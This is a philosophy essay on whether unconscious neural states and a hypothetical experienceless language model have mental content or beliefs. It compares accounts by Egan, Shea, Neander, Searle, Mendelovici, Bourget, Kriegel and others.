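Frances Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) gives a more deflationary account. She holds that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a system computes. In our example, the function maps a delay *t* to the angle whose sine is *ct*/*d*, so it maps 0.29 milliseconds to 30 degrees. Egan treats the ascription of contents such as directions as a *gloss* that the theorist adds to show how computing this function helps the woman find things in her normal surroundings. The best gloss may depend on what the theorist is explaining. It might mention direction in an explanation of why the woman turns her head, and the delay in an explanation of how neurons compare signals. On this view, we do not have to find out which of these the neurons really represent.

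None of these theories requires the neurons to have experience or to be connected with it. But the theories differ in how closely they connect the neurons' content with the content of conscious thought. Shea starts with subpersonal states and does not assume that his account extends to conscious ones. Neander treats the power to represent as a mark of the mental, and hopes that an account of simple sensory contents will be a step towards explaining more sophisticated ones. If she is right, the way the neurons are about a direction is a simple version of the way the woman's thoughts are about things.

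Egan's account is the easiest for defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory to accept. She credits the neurons with mathematical content, but this seems to require only that their states correspond to numbers in the right way, as the wheel positions in a mechanical calculator do. Any further content comes from the theorist's gloss. An eliminativist can therefore say that the neurons have no content of their own, and a derivativist can say that they have derived content because a conscious theorist supplies it. Egan makes neither claim, and her account does not depend on any theory of consciousness.

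### Whether eliminativism conflicts with the science

Searle's connection principle holds that an unconscious state is intentional only if it could become conscious, which seems to exclude the neurons' activity. The woman will not become conscious of a delay of 0.29 milliseconds, however hard she listens. If the neurons' activity represents the direction instead, she can become conscious of that, but Searle would still have to decide whether her experience is the neurons' state becoming conscious or merely one of its effects.

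In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle discusses a similar example. When people turn their heads while looking at something, their eyes turn the opposite way by just the right amount to keep it in view. Searle thinks that this is only a mechanism, to which people assign a function because they care about seeing clearly, and that the brain isn't unconsciously following a rule relating the two movements. He would presumably say that the woman's neurons likewise cause her head to turn but only behave *as if* they represented something. He presents his view as conflicting with cognitive science.

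Graham, Horgan and Tienson (2007) and Mendelovici also deny that such states are intentional, but see no conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they point out that everyone agrees these states have functional roles and track things in the environment, and that treating them as if they had certain contents can be useful. The main disagreement is whether the states really are intentional.

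The example supports them, because an eliminativist can accept the formula for the delay, Jeffress's hypothesis about the neurons and every prediction about headphones and divers. Neander and Shea say that the neurons really have content, but they explain this content in terms of functions and correlations that an eliminativist also accepts. So experiments on hearing are unlikely to settle the question. In earlier work, Kriegel similarly suggests that some versions of the claim that intentionality depends on consciousness are compatible with a naturalistic approach.

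Mendelovici can accept a scientist's statement that the neurons represent a direction. According to *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, she allows that causal relations may ground a kind of representation, which she calls *TR-representation*, but not intentionality. Subpersonal states have at most this weaker kind. They lack the derived representation that she attributes to standing beliefs, because people do not ascribe the contents of subpersonal states to themselves. By contrast, she thinks that the perceptions of people with blindsight, or of someone driving on autopilot, are probably experiences that the person does not notice.

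She also includes the rules of grammar and the "assumptions" of the visual system among subpersonal states with at most TR-representation. The auditory system seems to make similar assumptions. For instance, it turns the woman's head as if her ears were 0.2 metres apart. But perhaps no particular state of her brain represents this distance, and the connections between her neurons adjusted as she grew up until they produced the right turns. Eliminativism is therefore more plausible for some of these assumptions than for the neurons' activity, which is a definite event that varies with what is happening around her.

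Pitt also distinguishes unconscious thought from unconscious representation in general. He concedes that states in early processing may have intentionality "in some sense", but not in the way that thoughts do. He says that their contents are either indeterminate or impossible to think or judge. But some of the proposed contents can be thought, since anyone who has followed the sound example can think about a sound at 30 degrees or a delay of 0.29 milliseconds. So for these neurons, Pitt has to argue that the content is indeterminate. Neander and Shea would reply that their theories make direction the content, rather than delay, though each theory needs a special principle to do so.

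### What Horgan and Graham grant in 2012

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Horgan and Graham (2012) grant content to at least some subpersonal states, which would be a change from the paper that they wrote with Tienson in 2007. Pitt describes a more tentative paper, in which they consider three ways to deal with unconscious states:

- These states have no determinate content. It is only as if they had it, but this may be all that we need to explain what people do.
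- They have content because they could become conscious, as Searle thinks. Horgan and Graham object that some deeply repressed beliefs could not.
- They have content because they belong to a network that also includes conscious states. The conscious states are "anchor points", and an unconscious state has whatever content it gets from the one interpretation on which all the transitions between states make sense.

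According to Pitt, Horgan and Graham recognise that this last proposal is problematic because it requires a unique interpretation. They therefore seem to describe how unconscious states could have content without firmly concluding that they do. Pitt also says that the proposal assigns "personal-level" content, and mentions repressed beliefs and desires as an example. It is not clear that Horgan and Graham would extend it to states like the activity of the woman's neurons.

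If they did, the conscious anchor would be her experience of a phone to her right. It makes sense for a state that represents a sound at 30 degrees to produce this experience. But it also makes sense for a state that represents a delay of 0.29 milliseconds to produce it, if her brain is set up to work out direction from delays. So even in this simple case, the anchor does not clearly leave only one interpretation.

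Kriegel definitely grants such states derived content, but his account has a similar problem. His ideal interpreter knows the neurons' evolutionary history and how they would respond in every case in the table. But if Egan is right, the choice between the delay and the direction depends on what one wants to explain, and Kriegel's definition doesn't specify what the interpreter wants to explain. Perhaps a perfectly rational interpreter would agree with Neander that direction is the better choice. Otherwise, the neurons may have no definite content on Kriegel's account.

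### Bourget's isolated visual system

Bourget's general argument for derivation relies on the claim that every underived intentional state is an attitude or an experience. Early visual processing, implicit rules of grammar and the visual representations that help guide movement do not seem to be either. Bourget gives three replies, which he considers complementary.

He first questions whether the states are intentional. No established theory of intentionality would settle the matter, so he suggests comparing the states with clear examples such as beliefs and experiences. Someone could reasonably decide that states which merely carry information are too different from these examples, and call them non-mental representations that help to produce mental states.

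Bourget then argues that if such states are intentional, their intentionality is derived. He imagines removing a mouse's eyes and early visual system and keeping them working in isolation. He thinks we would probably not say that the isolated system had intentional states, and that it would seem further from having them than a digital camera does. This suggests to him that information-carrying states can be intentional only when they are properly integrated into a larger perceptual and cognitive system. He concludes that they could count as intentional only because of their relations to other intentional states.

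The last step is doubtful. If we removed the part of the woman's brain that compares signals from her ears, its neurons could still respond to delays, but they would no longer help to turn anything. Shea could say this is why the isolated neurons do not seem to represent a direction. We could test this by imagining them connected only to muscles that turn a pair of artificial ears towards sounds. If we then became more willing to say that the neurons represented a direction, they must have lacked a use rather than a relation to other intentional states.

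Neander might not agree that the isolated system has no content. A heart in a box on its way to a transplant still has the function of pumping blood, and a visual system may likewise keep its functions outside the mouse. Bourget can reply that this counts against explaining content by biological function. But then the argument depends on a judgement about a strange case, and people with different theories are likely to judge it differently.

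Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show where the content comes from. If the woman's neurons represent direction, disposition fits best of the kinds of derivation Bourget describes, since the neurons dispose her to hear the phone as being on her right. None of these kinds obviously works if the neurons represent the delay.

Bourget's remaining reply is that these states might be experiences that people cannot introspect. Mice probably have experiences without being able to introspect them, so an experience does not have to be introspectible. People have observed only introspectible experiences in themselves because they observed them by introspection. Bourget does not claim that experiences people cannot introspect exist, and recommends suspending judgement until there is a better theory. Pitt, Coleman and Mendelovici also allow that some unconscious states have phenomenal character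 that the person is unaware of.

This possibility protects the theory from refutation, but nobody can currently test it. It also leaves the question about the woman's neurons unanswered. A hidden experience would give them content through its phenomenal character, but nobody knows whether that experience would be of a delay, a direction or something else.

### Piccinini, Davies and different kinds of aboutness

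Piccinini calls the phenomenal intentionality theory a "nonstarter" as a general account, because he thinks it is obvious that much intentionality is unconscious. He recommends explaining unconscious intentionality first and bringing in consciousness only where it is needed. Rey goes further in *Intentionality Without Consciousness*, arguing that there could be thoughts about cats, colours and sounds, and even thoughts about other thoughts, without any of them being conscious.

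When someone questioned whether any intentionality is unconscious, Piccinini cited unconscious beliefs, desires and fears. Bourget, Kriegel and others explain how such states could get their content from conscious ones, so these examples alone do not refute the phenomenal intentionality theory. The woman's neurons are a better example for Piccinini, because it is much less obvious that their content depends on anyone's experience.

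Mendelovici replied to Piccinini in the comments on his post. She and Bourget distinguish the "hard problem" of explaining the feature that people notice in their own thoughts and perceptions from "easy problems", which include explaining representation in cognitive science. She agrees with Piccinini that a naturalistic theory is the best way to understand the representations that cognitive scientists posit. But she thinks that anyone who claims such a theory explains intentionality still has to show that these representations have the same feature as conscious thoughts.

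Piccinini answers that he is interested in the hard problem too, and that conscious and unconscious states share some important features, such as the ability to be directed at things that are false or do not exist. He also thinks that "personal" and "subpersonal" are only different ways of describing the mind, not different types of state. Mendelovici and Bourget argue that features such as the possibility of misrepresentation can occur without intentionality, so finding them in the brain is not enough to show that brain states are intentional.

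The sound example helps both sides. Mendelovici could compare the headphones with pollen. An immune system that attacks pollen is responding to it as it normally would to something dangerous, but most people would not conclude that the immune system has thoughts about danger. We can therefore explain why a response is inappropriate without supposing that anything in the body is about the world in the way a conscious thought is. On the other hand, the woman's neurons help produce an experience of a sound on her right, and this experience is wrong in exactly the cases where the neurons would be wrong if they represented direction. Piccinini could reasonably ask why we should posit two entirely different kinds of aboutness here.

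Mendelovici's best answer is that a cause need not resemble its effect, even when both vary with the same thing in the world. The vibrations of the woman's eardrums also vary with the phone's position and help to produce her experience, but few people think that the vibrations are about the phone. This answer is fair, but it shows only that the neurons *might* lack the feature that conscious thoughts have. To show that they do lack it, Mendelovici still has to rely on her general arguments that tracking and functional role cannot produce that feature.

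According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Davies (1995) argues that Searle might be right about one kind of intentionality, but that cognitive science also uses other kinds that do not depend on consciousness. On this view, the neurons could really be about a direction, although not in the way that the woman's conscious thoughts are.

Mendelovici almost agrees with Davies, since she too distinguishes the representation in conscious thought from the kind that cognitive scientists study. They differ over whether to call the second kind "intentionality". The choice of word matters because the moderate thesis covers *all* intentional states. If Davies is right to count the neurons' activity as intentional, and its content does not depend on experience, the thesis is false. A defender who does not want to follow Kriegel in deriving that content from an interpreter can restrict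 the thesis to the kind of aboutness found in conscious thought. This restriction is reasonable, but the thesis would then no longer claim to explain everything that cognitive scientists call representation, and theories like Shea's and Neander's would have to explain much of the rest.

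## Whether a system without experience can have derived content

The woman's auditory neurons may have no experience, but they are part of a conscious subject, and a computer program need not be. Suppose the monkey sanctuary uses a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of human writing, to answer visitors' questions and order the animals' food. When someone asks what monkeys eat, it prints "Monkeys like bananas". It orders bananas every week, but switches to figs when a keeper types that the monkeys have stopped liking bananas. Suppose also that the program has no experience and no disposition to have any, which may or may not be true of real programs.

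The program's words could be about monkeys even if the program doesn't believe that monkeys like bananas, just as a library book can contain the sentence "Monkeys like bananas" without believing anything.

### The words that the program prints

Bourget's idea of derivation through deference, which he does not apply to computer programs, seems to cover the program's words, but not yet any belief. On this view, "monkeys" on the screen is about monkeys because English speakers have thoughts about monkeys and use that word to express them. If the program prints "Bruno would swap two figs for a banana", the meanings of the words and the rules of English grammar are enough to give the sentence a meaning, even if no one has thought of it before.

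The name "Bruno" is less straightforward. Saul Kripke proposed that a name refers to someone through a chain of communication. The keepers name a monkey, and other people pick up the name from them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reports Steffen Koch's argument that such chains connect the names in a language model's answers with the people who wrote its training data. The article denies that the model's uses of names belong to these chains, but holds that the model's output can still have meaning and truth-value, and appeals to design intentions. One reason to doubt Koch's proposal is that Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and an unconscious program may have no intentions. But either explanation fits the phenomenal intentionality theory, as long as the intentions of the writers or designers get their content from experience.

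*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's explanation of how a language model's words can be about things, which does not mention anyone's experience. Grindrod applies Ruth Millikan's theory, on which words have truth conditions if they perform their function through a mapping between them and the world. He argues that a language model's words are about things because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world when it produces them. The paper replies that even if this is right, it leaves open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally, so it does not justify attributing mental properties to the model. Defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory can add that English words have their functions only because conscious people use and understand them.

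Pitt's view is stricter. He denies that words have meaning apart from people's experience of them, so he must say that the program's answer means nothing until someone reads it, and that even then only the reader's experience has meaning.

### Whose conscious thought a belief requires

The program's behaviour might lead someone to say that it believes monkeys like bananas. In his argument about Void, Bourget remarks that people say that computers "believe, learn, and see", but he is only describing how people talk, not claiming that computers have beliefs.

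On Searle's account, an unconscious belief is a structure that can cause a conscious thought. The program can cause one, since a visitor who reads its answer consciously thinks that monkeys like bananas. A book can do the same. To avoid attributing beliefs to books, Searle has to require that the thought occur in the subject who has the belief. He has a good reason to require this, because he thinks the way a belief represents something must matter to the believer. Under this requirement, the program has no beliefs.

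Loar, Horgan and their colleagues need a similar restriction. Suppose a keeper consciously thinks that if monkeys like bananas, he should buy more. He asks the program whether they do, reads its answer and decides to buy more. A stored state of the program has led him from one conscious thought to another, much as an unconscious belief would. If that state counts as part of the keeper's mind, the belief is his, not the program's. If the state belongs only to the program, there is no conscious state in the same system from which it could derive its content.

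On Pautz's account, the program has none of the simple beliefs that Karl has without language, because it has no experiences to give it reasons for them. Pautz also requires believers to understand the sentences they accept, at least minimally, so the program can have beliefs through the sentences it uses in planning what to order only if it understands them. He would probably say it doesn't understand any, though this depends on an account of understanding that the definition of the best interpretation doesn't supply.

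The implications of Bourget's account are less clear. If the conviction he requires is a feeling, the program has no disposition to think anything with conviction. But Bourget also suggests that a disposition to form other attitudes that fit with a belief might be enough. He describes thinking about something as a process involving representations of certain contents, and he does not say that the process must be conscious. If the program's internal representations got their content from English speakers by deference, the program might count as thinking about monkeys and as being disposed to have further thoughts about them. Its belief would then derive from its own thoughts, which would in turn derive from other people's experiences.

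Bourget does not draw this conclusion, and he could resist it by saying that deference only adds to what a thinker can already represent. The child who barely knows what a barrister is can still think about her father, and Bob can think of pink as the colour with a certain name. The program has no experiences from which to build even a partial thought of this kind. This seems the better reading, but it goes beyond what Bourget says about deference.

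Strawson and Pitt deny that even the sleeper's belief has content, so they would not attribute a contentful belief to the program. Coleman thinks that content rests on mental qualities and that these can exist without consciousness. On his view, whether a program without experience has content also depends on whether it has unconscious mental qualities.

### Content for the program or for someone else

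Mendelovici does give a verdict about artificial intelligence. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici says that belief requires the capacity to represent phenomenal contents, so a system without consciousness cannot have genuine beliefs. It can still have three kinds of belief-like state, none of which has to represent anything:

- A trait-belief is a set of dispositions. The program has one because it orders bananas and changes the order when it receives new information.
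- An internal-state-belief is an internal state that plays a role like the one Fodor gives to stored sentences. The program may have a state that tracks what monkeys eat and controls its orders.
- A folk-psychological-belief is one that people can usefully interpret a system as having. The keepers can predict the program's orders by supposing that it believes monkeys like bananas.

Mendelovici can therefore accept much of what other philosophers find in language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine these models' internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that the models satisfy key requirements of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. Mendelovici could say that satisfying these requirements gives a program internal-state-beliefs, but not intentionality or genuine beliefs.

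The program might also print the apparent self-ascription "I believe that monkeys like bananas". On Mendelovici's account, an ascription must itself have content before it can give content to anything else. The printed sentence has content for people who understand English, but the program has no phenomenal content with which to make its own ascription. Evidence that a program can report its internal states accurately would not change this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) allows that its results might be evidence of *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, verbal report and deliberate decisions, but states that they do not directly bear on phenomenal consciousness.

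Kriegel's definition, by contrast, does not require a believer to be conscious. If an ideal interpreter would ascribe to the program the belief that monkeys like bananas, the program's state has that content. (The thermostat example already raised the question of whether an interpreter who knew exactly how a machine worked would ascribe any beliefs to it.) Kriegel writes that intentionality can be "passed around" to things without phenomenal character. In *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, Ball suggests that the phenomenal approach is first-personal, while interpretationism is perhaps second-personal. Kriegel combines the two, since the program's state gets its content from an interpreter whose thought gets its content from the interpreter's own experience.

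Applied to the program, Mendelovici's objection to Kriegel becomes:

1. An ascription gives a thing content only for the ascriber and for those who accept the ascription.
2. The program is not the ideal interpreter, and without consciousness it cannot accept an ascription.
3. So the interpreter's ascription does not give the program's state any content for the program.
4. If the program believed that monkeys like bananas, its state would have that content for the program.
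5. So the interpreter's ascription does not give the program this belief.

The objection is easier to overlook with the sleeper, because she would accept the interpreter's ascription if someone woke her and told her about it. We might then think that the interpreter gives her a content that depends on her own disposition to accept it.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) contrasts a thought that has meaning for the subject who thinks it with derived intentionality, which outside agents, users or interpretive practices attribute to a system. The paper stays neutral about what intentionality is based on, so drawing this distinction does not require holding the phenomenal intentionality theory.

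Kriegel's best reply starts by distinguishing interpreting something from stipulating what it means. Mendelovici can let her pen stand for anyone she likes, so her choice gives other people no reason to agree. An ideal interpreter has to follow the evidence about the program, and if there is a single best interpretation, every ideal interpreter will reach it. The content is then no more private to one interpreter than a banana's yellowness is to one observer on a response-dependent view of colour. So an interpretation can give a thing content that holds for others besides the interpreter, and the objection's opening premise is too strong.

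On this reply, the program's state has no content *for the program*. But Kriegel can also reject the premise that belief requires such content. He thinks a phenomenally intentional state presents its content to its subject, and that phenomenal intentionality has important properties other kinds lack. During dreamless sleep, however, none of the sleeper's states present content to her either. If she can still have beliefs, it is not obvious why the program cannot.

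Mendelovici can answer that the sleeper would accept the content as her own on waking, whereas the program never could. Kriegel could agree that this is why only the sleeper has a belief, since he and Horgan suggested earlier that mental states must be suitably related to phenomenally intentional ones. The program would then have a state with derived content but no belief. This seems to be the most plausible version of his view, because it treats the program like a book without denying that either can carry meaningful information about monkeys. But he would have to give up the idea that someone else's consciousness could be enough for belief.

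The choice affects how cautious we should be about attributing beliefs to machines. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we should be more cautious about attributing phenomenal consciousness to language models than about attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires. Kriegel could accept this if meeting his definition of content were enough for a state to be a belief. Mendelovici could accept it for the three belief-like states, but not for genuine beliefs, which on her view require consciousness.

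The table gives the accounts' verdicts on a program without experience. Only Mendelovici directly states a verdict about belief. The other verdicts follow from the accounts' definitions, with the additions just described.

| Account | Printed words | The program's own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Meaning from people | None |
| Bourget | Content by deference | None, if belief requires felt conviction or deference requires prior thoughts |
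| Pautz | Meaning from human language | No simple beliefs, and probably no others |
| Kriegel | Content from interpretation | Possible, unless belief requires a link to the subject's own consciousness |
| Pitt | No meaning of their own | None |
| Mendelovici | Content for people who accept their meaning | None, but belief-like states are possible |

### Actual and merely possible machines

The moderate thesis is about actual intentional states. On the usual understanding of "actual", it therefore covers every program that people have built or will build, but not a machine that nobody ever builds.

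This makes the thesis a poor guide to what an unusual machine would be like. Suppose engineers have designed one and want to know whether its states would be about anything. The thesis implies that if they build it, it will not have intentional states that are independent of experience. But a sceptic can reply that nobody has shown this, and that building the machine could make the thesis false. The defender needs an argument about what content requires, because a generalisation about what exists is not enough to answer the sceptic.

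One argument of this kind is that functional role alone does not explain why a state represents anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to tracking theories, that it is mysterious how tracking something could make it available for a subject to think about. If functional role and tracking are not sufficient for content, they are not sufficient in a merely possible machine either. This does not show that only consciousness could be sufficient, because such a machine might have some other ingredient that nobody has thought of.

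Bourget's derivation thesis, by contrast, covers *all possible* states. So if the engineers' machine has no experience, each of its intentional states must depend on other intentional states, whether or not anyone builds it. But this does not settle whether the machine could have beliefs, a question that *The Mental Lives of Zombies* raises about zombies. Even if the machine were alone in a universe where nothing is ever conscious, the thesis would allow it to have beliefs that depend only on one another. Bourget's strong derivation thesis requires a connection with experience, but if merely possible experiences count, as they do in his later definition with Mendelovici, it does not clearly rule out such beliefs either. To rule them out, he would have to require a connection with actual experiences or with experiences that the machine itself could have.

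Bourget's claims do rule out a machine with *underived* content and no experience, because he identifies underived intentional states with phenomenal ones. He does not assume that consciousness is beyond scientific explanation, and he allows that a causal or informational theory might explain underived intentionality. If such a theory were true and the sanctuary's program met its conditions, the program would have experiences after all. If it has none, Bourget must say either that the program does not meet the conditions or that the theory does not explain underived intentionality.
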